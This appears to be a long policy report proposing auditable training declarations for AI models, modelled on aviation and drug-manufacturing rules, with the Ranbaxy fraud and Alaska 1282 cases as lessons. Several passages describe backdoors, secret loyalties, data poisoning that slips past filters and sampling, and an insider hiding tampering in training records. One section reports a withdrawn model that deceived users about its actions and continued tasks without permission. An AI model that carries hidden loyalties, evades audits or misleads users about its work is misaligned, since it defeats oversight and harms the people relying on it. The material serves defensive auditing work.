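Reinforcement learning raises a separate question, since a developer can use it and then freeze the model before installation. The committee behind ED-324 has put off dealing with it fully. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a planned report on reinforcement learning and the gaps it exposes in the standard, with a target date of 30 June 2027. This is a significant omission for anyone hoping to apply the standard to language models, because Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning during reinforcement learning.

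### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

European drug regulators have proposed a stricter approach. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft addition to the European GMP rules, covers AI models in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S, an organisation through which national drug inspectorates cooperate, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission.

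For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they no longer change in response to new data, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Companies should not use generative AI or large language models for these purposes. They may use them for less important work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

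A tablet factory might use a camera and a model to reject chipped tablets. Before acceptance testing, somebody who knows the process has to describe the model's task and the full range of images it will receive, including rare ones. The company divides that range into subgroups, such as small chips, large chips and cracks, and approves the acceptance criteria. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to have measured how well that process performs. If human inspectors catch 96% of chipped tablets, a model that catches 94% fails.

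Each subgroup needs enough test images to support a conclusion. Suppose the model rejects all 300 chipped tablets in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of rejecting them all, so the company can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the test had only 30 chipped tablets and the model rejected them all, the company could say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 10%. Both calculations assume that the test tablets resemble the ones the factory will make.

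Much of the draft is about keeping test data separate from model development. The company must set the test data aside before training, and developers must never have had access to them. It has to store these data in one protected place, log who opens them, and record when and how many times it uses them. The count matters because a team that tries 20 versions of a model on the same images and keeps the best one has chosen it partly for luck. If a company is too small to separate the staff who handle test data from those who develop the model, a person who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

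Once the model passes, the company must put it under configuration control and be able to detect unauthorised changes. If the model, the equipment around it or the objects it examines change, the company must decide whether to retest the model. A new tablet coating could therefore lead to a new test even if the model is unchanged. Staff must also monitor whether the images are still within the range the company described.

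Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by a compliance consultant, describes a drug company that used a model to read deviation reports and propose how serious each deviation was. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the model had rated every deviation from one site low or medium, although some should have been high. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it was looking for words such as "sterile" in reports from a packaging site. The company now requires an assessment and a formal change before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

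The case is also evidence against relying on human review alone. The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance as it would any manual process. In this case, the reviewers saw one plausible answer at a time, and the mistake became visible only when somebody put several months of answers together.

### Will the ban on generative models survive?

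Requiring a deterministic model is a rather crude test of safety, because determinism helps an inspector reproduce a mistake but does not make the next one predictable. A deterministic model that inspects tablets by camera could accept one photograph of a chipped tablet and reject another that a person could not tell apart from it. A language model with frozen weights is already static, and engineers can make its output repeatable, though this slows it down somewhat. The draft's ban would still cover it, because the ban explicitly includes language models.

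Many companies objected to the ban. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and produced about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In an interview with Bioprocess Online (2026), Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said the feedback favoured judging each use by its risk rather than classifying models by their technology. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reconsidering its position and has asked experts about guardrails and other ways to reduce the risks. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and the first topic in its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how adaptive and probabilistic models might gain acceptance.

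In February 2026 the agency expected to finish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft at the start of November, so its restrictions are not in force and may change.

Dropping the ban might make less difference than its critics hope. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models would still have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements. A drug company cannot prove that its test questions were absent from training if it does not know what the model was trained on. The draft also requires the features behind a decision to be identified, but a language model's explanation may be made up afterwards and not reflect how it reached the decision. The probabilities it assigns to words also do not measure whether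 its answer is true.

A declared training process could reduce the first of these problems. If an auditor had confirmed the list of training data, a drug company could check its test questions against that list, or at least pay the auditor to do so confidentially.

### The FDA's plans for changing medical devices

American medical device regulators have been more willing to let a learned component change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, much as a drug company can under an ICH Q12 protocol.

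FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final text differed little from the draft, except that its title now covers AI in general instead of only machine learning. FDA's current version (2025), issued that August, keeps the same three parts.

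The FDA illustrates them with several imaginary devices. One is intensive-care software that monitors a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. In a summary by StarFish Medical, a device design company, the manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data from real patients to reduce false alarms. The figures below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

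**The description of modifications** lists the planned changes and the performance each should achieve. For example, the manufacturer might promise to cut false alarms from ten a day to seven or fewer without lowering sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, by more than two percentage points.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users. It must include acceptance criteria, and the guidance also asks the manufacturer to link each planned change to the methods that support it. For a retrained model, the protocol is already a declared training process on a small scale.

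Suppose the old model detects 95% of emergencies and the new one detects 94.5%, each in a separate test of 1,000 emergencies. The measured drop is half a point, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 1.5. The new model fails because the manufacturer cannot rule out a loss of more than two points. With 4,000 emergencies in each test and the same percentages, the worst plausible loss would be about 1.5 points, and the new model would pass.

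The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the plan and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. One benefit of fewer false alarms is that nurses are less likely to start ignoring alarms. But if the new data comes mainly from large hospitals, the model could get worse for patients elsewhere. The manufacturer could respond by testing the model separately on patients from each type of hospital and keeping the old version ready to reinstall.

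A plan of this kind would not let the manufacturer add a new function, such as predicting an emergency an hour ahead. According to StarFish Medical, a change outside the plan presumably needs a new application, as does a planned change for which the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol. The manufacturer must also state in the device's labelling that there is a plan and what has changed under it.

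Small permitted losses could add up if the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before. Five updates that each lost two points would take sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Comparing every version with the original would be safer. US law has a similar safeguard for the many devices that reach the market because they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan.

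The FDA's guidance covers software that updates itself, which the European draft for drug factories does not. The manufacturer must still say in advance what may change and which tests each update must pass. The device can therefore keep learning, but only towards a result the manufacturer has already specified.

### Which assumptions does a general-purpose model meet?

The rules differ on whether a model may change after approval but otherwise rely on much the same conditions. A general-purpose language model meets one of these conditions fairly well.

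| Assumption | Learned component in these rules | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Find a runway, reject a chipped tablet or detect an emergency | No, because users choose the task |
| Stated operating range | Listed weather, defects or patients | No, because almost any text can be an input |
| Representative test data | Separate examples from the whole range | Partly, for common uses that the developer can sample |
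| Frozen before use | One tested version, or updates within an agreed plan | Mostly, for a particular release |

A version number that covers only a model's weights is too narrow. With the weights frozen, a developer can still change the instructions that accompany every conversation, the filters or the tools the model can use, and any of these changes could alter the model's behaviour. Annex 22 would put the whole system under change control for this reason.

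Test data are a harder problem. A developer with millions of users can get a good picture of ordinary use from a random sample of their requests. But a request for help with a weapon might be one in a million, and the people making it would try to disguise it. The developer has to invent test cases for these, so it measures only how the model handles attacks its own staff can think of. Users also find new uses after release, and the old sample then no longer represents how people use the model.

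The first two assumptions do not hold for the model as a whole, but they can hold for a particular use of it. A drug company might use a language model only to classify deviation reports from one factory. It could describe that task, collect past reports and measure how often the model agrees with experts. The risk-based approach that Cuddy described would probably lead regulators towards this kind of evaluation. But the result would apply only to that company's use, so the model's developer could not cite it as evidence about other companies' uses.

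A change control plan has the same limit. For the patient monitor, sensitivity and false alarms cover most of what could go wrong. A language model's developer could promise to retrain it to refuse fewer harmless medical questions and test that it still refuses dangerous ones, but the retraining could also change behavior that the plan doesn't test. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A plan that tested only the model's coding would not have detected this.

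## Would such records expose an insider who tampers with training?

A developer's own staff would write most of a run record, so an employee who tampered with a model could tamper with the record too. The aviation and drug systems mainly guard against mistakes and carelessness and depend heavily on honest record-keeping. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) quotes Gary Buehler, who led the FDA's office of generic drugs for ten years, as saying that its approval system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

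Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly wants its next model to recommend one supplier's products to government buyers. She could give the model extra training and leave it out of the run record. She could record her own material under the name of an approved dataset. Or she could propose the material as useful business examples, get it approved, and record it correctly, hiding only her purpose.

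| Tampering | What an avionics baseline can do | What a batch record can do |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | A changed file no longer matches its approved fingerprint | The yield may fall outside its limits |
| False entry | Rebuilding from the listed files gives a different program | Another signature or record may contradict the entry |
| Hidden purpose | Tracing can reveal code that no requirement calls for | Product tests can reveal the harm, if one of them measures it |

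The avionics checks are weaker for a model in training, because its fingerprint normally changes at every step and nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

### The door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an airline does not need an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have stopped the plug moving upwards were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

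Boeing staff had taken out the plug's bolts and opened it at the factory in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure called for a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reassembly and required a quality inspector to check the result, but nobody wrote one. On the evening of 19 September, somebody closed the plug without the bolts, during a shift when no one authorised to do that work was on duty.

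The next day, an inspector gave final approval for a related job by confirming that the steps for the rivet repair had signatures, without looking at the aircraft. Because no one had recorded the plug's removal, nothing in the paperwork suggested that it needed checking.

Investigators worked out much of the story from other evidence. Badge logs placed the door team's manager and four of its members at the fuselage on the morning when the plug was open. Employees also exchanged text messages about refitting the interior, and one included a photograph of the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible locations. But investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug. No one they heard from said they knew, and staff did not usually log their badges in their normal work areas.

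The NTSB treated the missing record as an error rather than sabotage, and plenty of evidence pointed to confusion. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and had more exceptions than directions about when to write a record. Staff had struggled to follow them for at least ten years. Boeing had paperwork for 62 other times since 2018 when staff had opened or removed such a plug, but that count excludes any that nobody recorded.

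A saboteur could have left the same gap in the paperwork. When honest omissions are common, a deliberate one looks less suspicious, so fixing a confusing procedure helps security as well as safety. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* criticises the FAA for failing to ensure that Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in this process.

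Boeing has also been working on extra devices that would hold the plug in place if the bolts were missing. Workers could not fit the interior panels until those devices were engaged, and lanyards would leave any removed bolts hanging in view. A training system could similarly block the next stage unless the weights and data matched approved fingerprints, so an engineer who forgot to record a step would find out immediately.

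### How Ranbaxy's false records came to light

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generic medicines around the world. Its fraud began to emerge in 2004, when the World Health Organization inspected Vimta Laboratories, a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. Results that should have varied from patient to patient were identical. Vimta told Eban that it had carried out the studies as required and did not know what Ranbaxy had submitted to the WHO.

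Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's head of research, then asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to investigate all the company's products. Thakur's staff compared the manufacturing data with what Ranbaxy had told regulators. Of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, the company had fully and accurately tested only eight. Kumar told a board committee that Ranbaxy had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed taking the affected drugs off the market, but no one responded, and he resigned within two days.

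Another employee, Kathy Spreen, became suspicious because graphs of how much of Ranbaxy's drug reached the bloodstream matched those for the brand-name drug perfectly, when even two batches from the same factory normally differ a little. An auditor of a training run could look for similarly implausible data, since real loss curves are noisy and a forged one may be too smooth.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and passed it. Thakur, who had left the company, contacted the agency in August 2005, and inspectors, who now knew where to look, returned in February 2006. They found that staff routinely threw away raw data. Refrigerators held hundreds of samples awaiting tests in studies of how the drugs aged. Cold storage can make a drug appear to last longer than it does, and according to an FDA letter, the logbooks did not identify the samples or show how long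 they had been there.

In March 2008, inspectors found 14 equipment-cleaning records signed or initialed by employees who had supposedly checked the work. The FDA said it had no assurance that these employees had been present. Eban also reports that supervisors had signed for critical manufacturing steps on days when they were not at the plant. The second-person check had added another false entry to the record, and inspectors could expose it only by finding out where the signatories had been.

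The FDA stopped imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008. In February 2009, it put the company's Paonta Sahib plant under its Application Integrity Policy, so Ranbaxy had to prove that its data were genuine before the agency would consider new applications from the plant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty on 13 May 2013 to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two Indian plants. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims.

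### Making false records harder to keep up

Drug regulators use the term "data integrity" for records that are complete, accurate and traceable to the people who made them. To achieve this, a contract laboratory that Eban visited in New Jersey required staff to write results in black ink, check them in red, and keep all data. It banned correction fluid, and declaring a test result invalid triggered an inspection.

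The electronic equivalent is an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. The FDA found that computers at the drug maker Ranbaxy lacked this protection, according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in drug and device regulation. Staff could delete raw test files without leaving any evidence of the test, and they had overwritten files until they got acceptable results. Ranbaxy was already under a court-enforced agreement to improve its data.

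An audit trail is much less useful if the people under suspicion control it. Thakur resigned from Ranbaxy after the company accused him of misusing his office computer. He says the company's IT department had planted his computer's address in the server records. An AI company could reduce the risk of falsified records by sending its training logs to storage that neither the training team nor its managers can alter.

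Giving notice of an inspection, or waiting for documents during one, also gives staff time to forge records. In 2006, the FDA gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, and Thakur warned the agency that senior managers were stationed at the plants to produce the documents inspectors might want. His team had earlier heard that staff had forged a procedure and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old. The FDA officials who requested the inspection recommended that inspectors collect documents the same day they asked for them.

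RAPS reports that an inspector at Wockhardt, another Indian drug company, saw documents in a waste area and asked an employee to bring them to him. The employee brought different ones and said there were no others. The inspector went back and found the original documents, including master batch records, in another bag. An auditor of an AI company should therefore be able to take records directly from the archive, without notice, instead of asking staff to select them.

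US law already required drug makers to have an independent quality unit. The January 2012 consent decree that Ranbaxy signed before its guilty plea also required the company to create an office of data reliability to audit applications before submission. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ranbaxy also had to hire an outside auditor. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that one named person had to be responsible for all quality work.

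An internal quality unit can stop a dishonest factory manager, but it may not be able to stop a chief executive. Kumar took his findings to the top of the company without success. An outside auditor is more useful in that situation, provided the auditor can report to someone outside the company.

Ranbaxy had also found ways around earlier reforms. After a fraud scandal among American generic manufacturers in the 1980s, the FDA began requiring three sizeable trial batches and tests by an independent company. Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy sometimes tested small research batches and passed them off as the larger ones. It had also used brand-name drugs in place of its own. The tests could then be genuine even though patients would get a different product. An AI developer could similarly give its auditor one model and its customers another, but the auditor can catch this by comparing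 the fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

None of these defences removes the need for whistleblowers. Thakur first wrote to regulators under a false name and got no reply. After he contacted the FDA's commissioner and spoke to officials, the agency announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug. An official explained that the approval predated his contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. The guilty plea came nearly eight years after his first message, and he received about $48.6 million as the whistleblower, according to Business Standard.

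If an AI developer had declared its training process, an employee who noticed an unlisted training run could report a specific false statement, and an auditor would know which logs to request. Without a declaration, the employee might only be able to say that the run looked odd.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines how someone might secretly alter an AI model and how a developer could stop them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about changes that make the model serve the attacker. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance somebody's interests across many situations, without waiting for a trigger. Backdoors are already feasible, but Banerjee and Aarne believed that models were not yet capable enough for the more sophisticated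 kind of secret loyalty, though they might be soon.

They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. Executives deserve particular attention because they can often override security controls and give business reasons for unusual access. Junior researchers are also a risk because they work directly with the data and weights.

The first of the four recommended defences is to secure the infrastructure, including by restricting access, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, and requiring more than one person to approve a change to a dataset or the release of a model. These measures make it harder to omit a step or falsify an entry, but they also slow legitimate work. A complete record of every training step would also require enormous storage. One copy of a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, takes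 about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 copies would take 320,000 terabytes. Storing only fingerprints of the copies would take almost no space, but an auditor could not restart training from them.

Auditing the data could expose harmful material even if somebody had approved it. A developer would record where each item came from and use filters to remove suspicious ones. But a few bad documents may be enough to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If a developer hid that many among 10 billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Sampling works better for common errors, such as Anthropic's 8% grading error, which reading 100 examples could have exposed. Filters are better at finding rare documents because they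 can check every one, although researchers have already produced poisoned data that current filters miss.

Developers can also audit the model itself. Asking it questions is unlikely to reveal a well-hidden backdoor, because the auditor would have to happen to use the trigger. Examining the weights can work better, but it takes substantial resources for a large model, and an attacker may design the change to escape detection. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint and keeping signed records of how the developer made each one. If a suspicious behaviour appeared between two checkpoints, investigators could begin with the data used between them.

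The remaining defence, AI control, is meant for tampering that escapes detection. The developer monitors the model in use, restricts what it can do, and isolates it from important systems. This could limit the harm even if every earlier check failed. The paper calls it the least developed of the four.

### When the record is true

Ranbaxy also disclosed at least one change while hiding part of its purpose. In 2005, it was moving production of its American drugs and some HIV medicines from its Dewas plant to Paonta Sahib. It told a Unicef official that moving an AIDS drug would help it meet high demand. Four days later, a manager wrote in an internal email, "The last thing we want is to have another inspection at Dewas". Eban reports that executives also hoped the move would stop regulators discovering their earlier fraud. An auditor who checked only whether the company had changed factories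 would have found the record correct.

The engineer who wants her model to favour a supplier could exploit the same gap. Her colleagues might read the business examples, find them useful, and approve them. In ordinary avionics software, a reviewer could find the line of code that singled out the supplier and ask which requirement it served. But a dataset can affect a model in ways reviewers do not notice, as Zhang and colleagues found when popular chemistry answers made their model misaligned.

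The auditor therefore has to test the finished model, and the training record can make those tests more effective. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that no team found it without access to both the weights and the training data. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors have only that access.

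This is encouraging evidence for keeping the data, but it comes from one experiment. The successful auditors also had the weights, so the result does not show how much the data alone would have helped. They also knew there was something to find. If a real insider left the crucial material out of the record, auditors would be searching data that did not contain it.

An accurate record is most useful once somebody has found the tampering. Investigators could see who proposed and who approved the supplier's examples, then look for other models trained on the same data and anything else the engineer had added. Her name in the record would not prove she meant harm, because an honest employee might have proposed the same examples after somebody else had altered them.

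### Recording training in hardware

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if the computers made a record that employees could not forge. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a working prototype that uses a trusted platform module, a security chip found in most servers. As the computer starts, the system takes fingerprints of its basic software, so that any alteration shows up. It then produces a certificate linking the training code, the data and the starting model to the finished weights.

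An auditor could check a series of certificates for missing steps. Suppose the pretraining certificate ends with model A, and fine-tuning should turn A into model B. If an engineer secretly trains A overnight, its fingerprint changes, and the fine-tuning certificate will begin with a model that doesn't match the one in the pretraining certificate. She could get a certificate for the overnight training, but then the auditor would see that extra step. The auditor would also have to check that B is the model the company released, in case she trained it again after fine-tuning.

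The certificates would also help expose false entries. If an insider saved her own material under the name of an approved dataset, its fingerprint would not match the approved one. But someone has to keep the approved fingerprint where she cannot change it, and the auditor still needs access to the data to know what the fingerprint represents.

The prototype covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Aguirre and Millet described it in July 2024, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. Extending the method to a frontier run would take substantial engineering work.

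A more basic limit would remain even if the engineering worked perfectly, because the hardware can authenticate what the company ran but not why an employee wanted to run it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but they also acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned data. The acknowledgement is more convincing, because a poisoned dataset has a fingerprint just as a clean one does. If the engineer's colleagues had approved her business examples, the chip would issue a valid certificate for the training run she had tampered with.

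## What could a declaration built on these precedents contain?

A declaration modelled on the aviation and drug rules could have three parts: items the developer fixes, items that may vary within preset limits, and a run record that includes every deviation. This is a proposed design, not an existing scheme. Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose model, so the design also includes hold points, where training stops until somebody has reviewed tests of the current checkpoint.

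Suppose a company plans to pretrain a model on 10 trillion tokens and then give it 2 million episodes of reinforcement learning. At 10 million tokens per batch, pretraining takes a million steps. The run and its figures are invented. The declaration might include these entries:

| Item | What the company declares | Room to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Version 4 of the filter processes every document | None |
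| Reward graders | Listed versions, none of which receives the model's reasoning | None |
| Share of code | 20% of every 100 billion tokens | 3 percentage points either way |
| Loss spikes | Return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches since then | Up to 20 restarts and 50 billion skipped tokens |
| Hold points | Seven, each with its own tests and limits | Reviewers may add tests but not remove them |

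The company treats the filter and the graders like files in an avionics baseline. To change any of them, it has to approve a new version of the declaration and keep the old version. Each entry describes something an auditor can check. Using a log to confirm that a particular filter processed every document would be much easier than confirming that the data contain nothing dangerous.

The range for code works like the limits in a master batch record. The rule for loss spikes is a pre-approved change protocol, like the FDA's change plans for medical devices, except that the company approves it instead of the FDA.

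The range has to apply to short stretches of training. If the company used 20% code for the first 6.5 trillion tokens and 28% for the rest, the average for the whole run would be 22.8%, which is within the three-point range even though the company changed its recipe substantially.

Someone outside the training team approves changes and can stop the run. This person should not be the auditor, who would then have to check their own decisions. As in a tablet factory, a change that begins before approval is a deviation.

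### What happens at a hold point

The company pauses training after 3 trillion and 6.5 trillion tokens, at the end of pretraining, and after every 500,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. Staff test the checkpoint each time, and the approver compares the results with limits the company set before the run.

The company can base these limits on smaller models for some abilities. For behaviour such as honesty, it can require the new model to do at least as well as the previous one. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it would continue with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model,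 which would amount to returning to an earlier checkpoint.

According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI already requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The invented company would also stop for review within each stage of training, when it has spent less on the model and may find it easier to change course.

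A company could also base hold points on a model's capabilities instead of the amount of training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because those values come from the company's internal code.

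Hold points replace only part of the missing specification, because the tests can miss faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited use. Reviewers at a hold point therefore need to be able to add tests.

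They also need a separate way to stop training in an emergency, because a scheduled hold point could come days too late to stop a model that is breaking into another company's computers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "control room" at OpenAI that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

### One run and four statements

At step 412,240 of the invented run, the loss jumps. The protocol applies once the loss has stayed at least 0.2 above its recent average for 50 steps, so the program stops at step 412,290. It returns to the checkpoint from step 412,000, skips the 290 batches since then, and continues with the same settings. This is the seventh restart, and the company has now skipped 14 billion tokens in total, so it is well within both limits. No one has to approve the restart, and the auditor can check it against the logged loss. The auditor could sign this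 sentence:

> The developer restarted pretraining seven times after loss spikes, each time following its declared protocol.

If the engineers had also lowered the learning rate, as Meta's did while training OPT, they would have needed approval.

The model reaches a hold point at 6.5 trillion tokens and scores 41% on a coding test. The team had expected 48%, based on results from smaller models. It proposes raising the share of code from 20% to 28% for the remaining 3.5 trillion tokens, which would replace 280 billion tokens of web text with code. Because 28% is outside the range, the approver asks for a trial and sets the criteria before it begins: coding must improve by at least two points, and no other declared test may get worse by more than one.

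The team trains two copies of the checkpoint on 50 billion tokens each, one with 20% code and one with 28%. The copy with more code does three points better on the coding test and stays within the other limits. The approver accepts the change, and the company issues a new version of the declaration. The auditor could then sign:

> The developer raised the share of code from 20% to 28% after 6.5 trillion tokens, having approved the change under its declared procedure.

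The auditor could not say that the company had followed its original declaration throughout. The trial also does not prove that the change is harmless, because an effect might appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens or in behaviour that nobody tested.

The next problem appears after a million episodes of reinforcement learning, when the model's answers have become twice as long but people like them no better. The grader had passed its original test by agreeing with people on 83% of 1,000 pairs of answers, where the minimum was 80%. The team collects 400 new pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the grader agrees with them on only 55%.

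A replacement agrees on 84% of these pairs and 86% of the original ones. Before approving it, the approver also asks the team to confirm that its scores do not depend on the model's reasoning. The team then trains a copy of the checkpoint with the new grader for 20,000 episodes and repeats the hold-point tests, because the earlier results came from a model trained with the old grader. The results are within the limits, and the auditor could sign:

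> The developer replaced its reward grader after 1 million episodes. Before the replacement, it approved the change and completed the required tests, and the results were within the set limits.

Three months after release, an engineer discovers that one practice environment had sent the model's reasoning to the grader in 6,000 of the 2 million episodes, or 0.3%. This was unintentional but is still a deviation. The company had also used the released model to write training examples for a smaller model, which is also on sale.

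The auditor had read a random sample of 300 inputs to the graders and seen no reasoning in any of them. At a rate of 0.3%, a sample of that size has about a 41% chance of missing the fault. An auditor who had written that no grader saw the model's reasoning would have signed a false statement. One who had written only that the sample contained no such case would still be right, although readers might have taken too much comfort from it. After the discovery, the auditor could sign:

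> Contrary to its declaration, the developer exposed the model's reasoning to a grader in at least 6,000 episodes, affecting the released model and a smaller model trained on its output.

The words "at least" matter because another environment may have the same fault. The company should add the discovery to the run record without altering the original entries, so that an investigator can see what staff knew at the time of release. The old attestation also needs a rule for when it expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

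### How much evidence is behind the signature

All four statements could be true but rest on different amounts of evidence. At AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, an auditor might check the seven restarts using logs that the company had selected. AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, so the auditor might take the logs directly from the archive, interview the engineers, and compare the restarts with the computing time used.

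Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level would justify stating in the declaration that the company did no undeclared training. That statement would require AAL-4, which involves continuous verification that can withstand deception.

Their proposal is also much broader than a training declaration. It covers how a company secures its models, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm without going on sale. It would also let auditors choose their own measures and criteria. An auditor of the invented run should therefore be able to add a hold-point test, rather than only confirm that the company ran the tests it had chosen.

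OpenAI began a programme in November 2026 that gives outsiders some of the necessary access. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces some of the terms. Apollo has a team of six for four months to assess claims including "Training did not incentivize subversion". For this it will see records of interventions during training, which are similar to part of a run record. The claim about subversion is more useful than any of the four statements about the invented run because it concerns what the training encouraged the model to do. It is also harder to establish, since a developer can follow its recipe exactly and still reward bad behaviour by accident.

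Zvi points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit against a declaration would check this for training, but someone would have to write the declaration first.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI describes this as a goal it is working towards and doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had reported introducing safety cases.

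Several of OpenAI's guidelines would fit the invented declaration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training datasets both by hand and with AI agents, keep the model's reasoning from automated graders, and store transcripts where nobody can edit them. The stored transcripts would help the invented company count its 6,000 faulty episodes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of data. Tracing those uses would lead the company to its smaller model.

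The guidelines also let several senior managers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and the research lead, each veto a training run. Giving the research lead a veto does no harm, because any of the others can still stop the run. But they all work for the company, and Zvi would ideally also give vetoes to its board and some of its technical staff. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover the change in the share of code during pretraining.

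A safety case, unlike a declaration, has to explain why the model is safe, but that explanation may depend on facts about training that nobody outside the company has checked.

Researchers disagree about how to make such a case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the existing work on frontier AI for relying on tests of the finished model. It contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development as well as tests at the end. A run record would provide some of the missing evidence about development, including why staff changed the grader and what they knew at the time.

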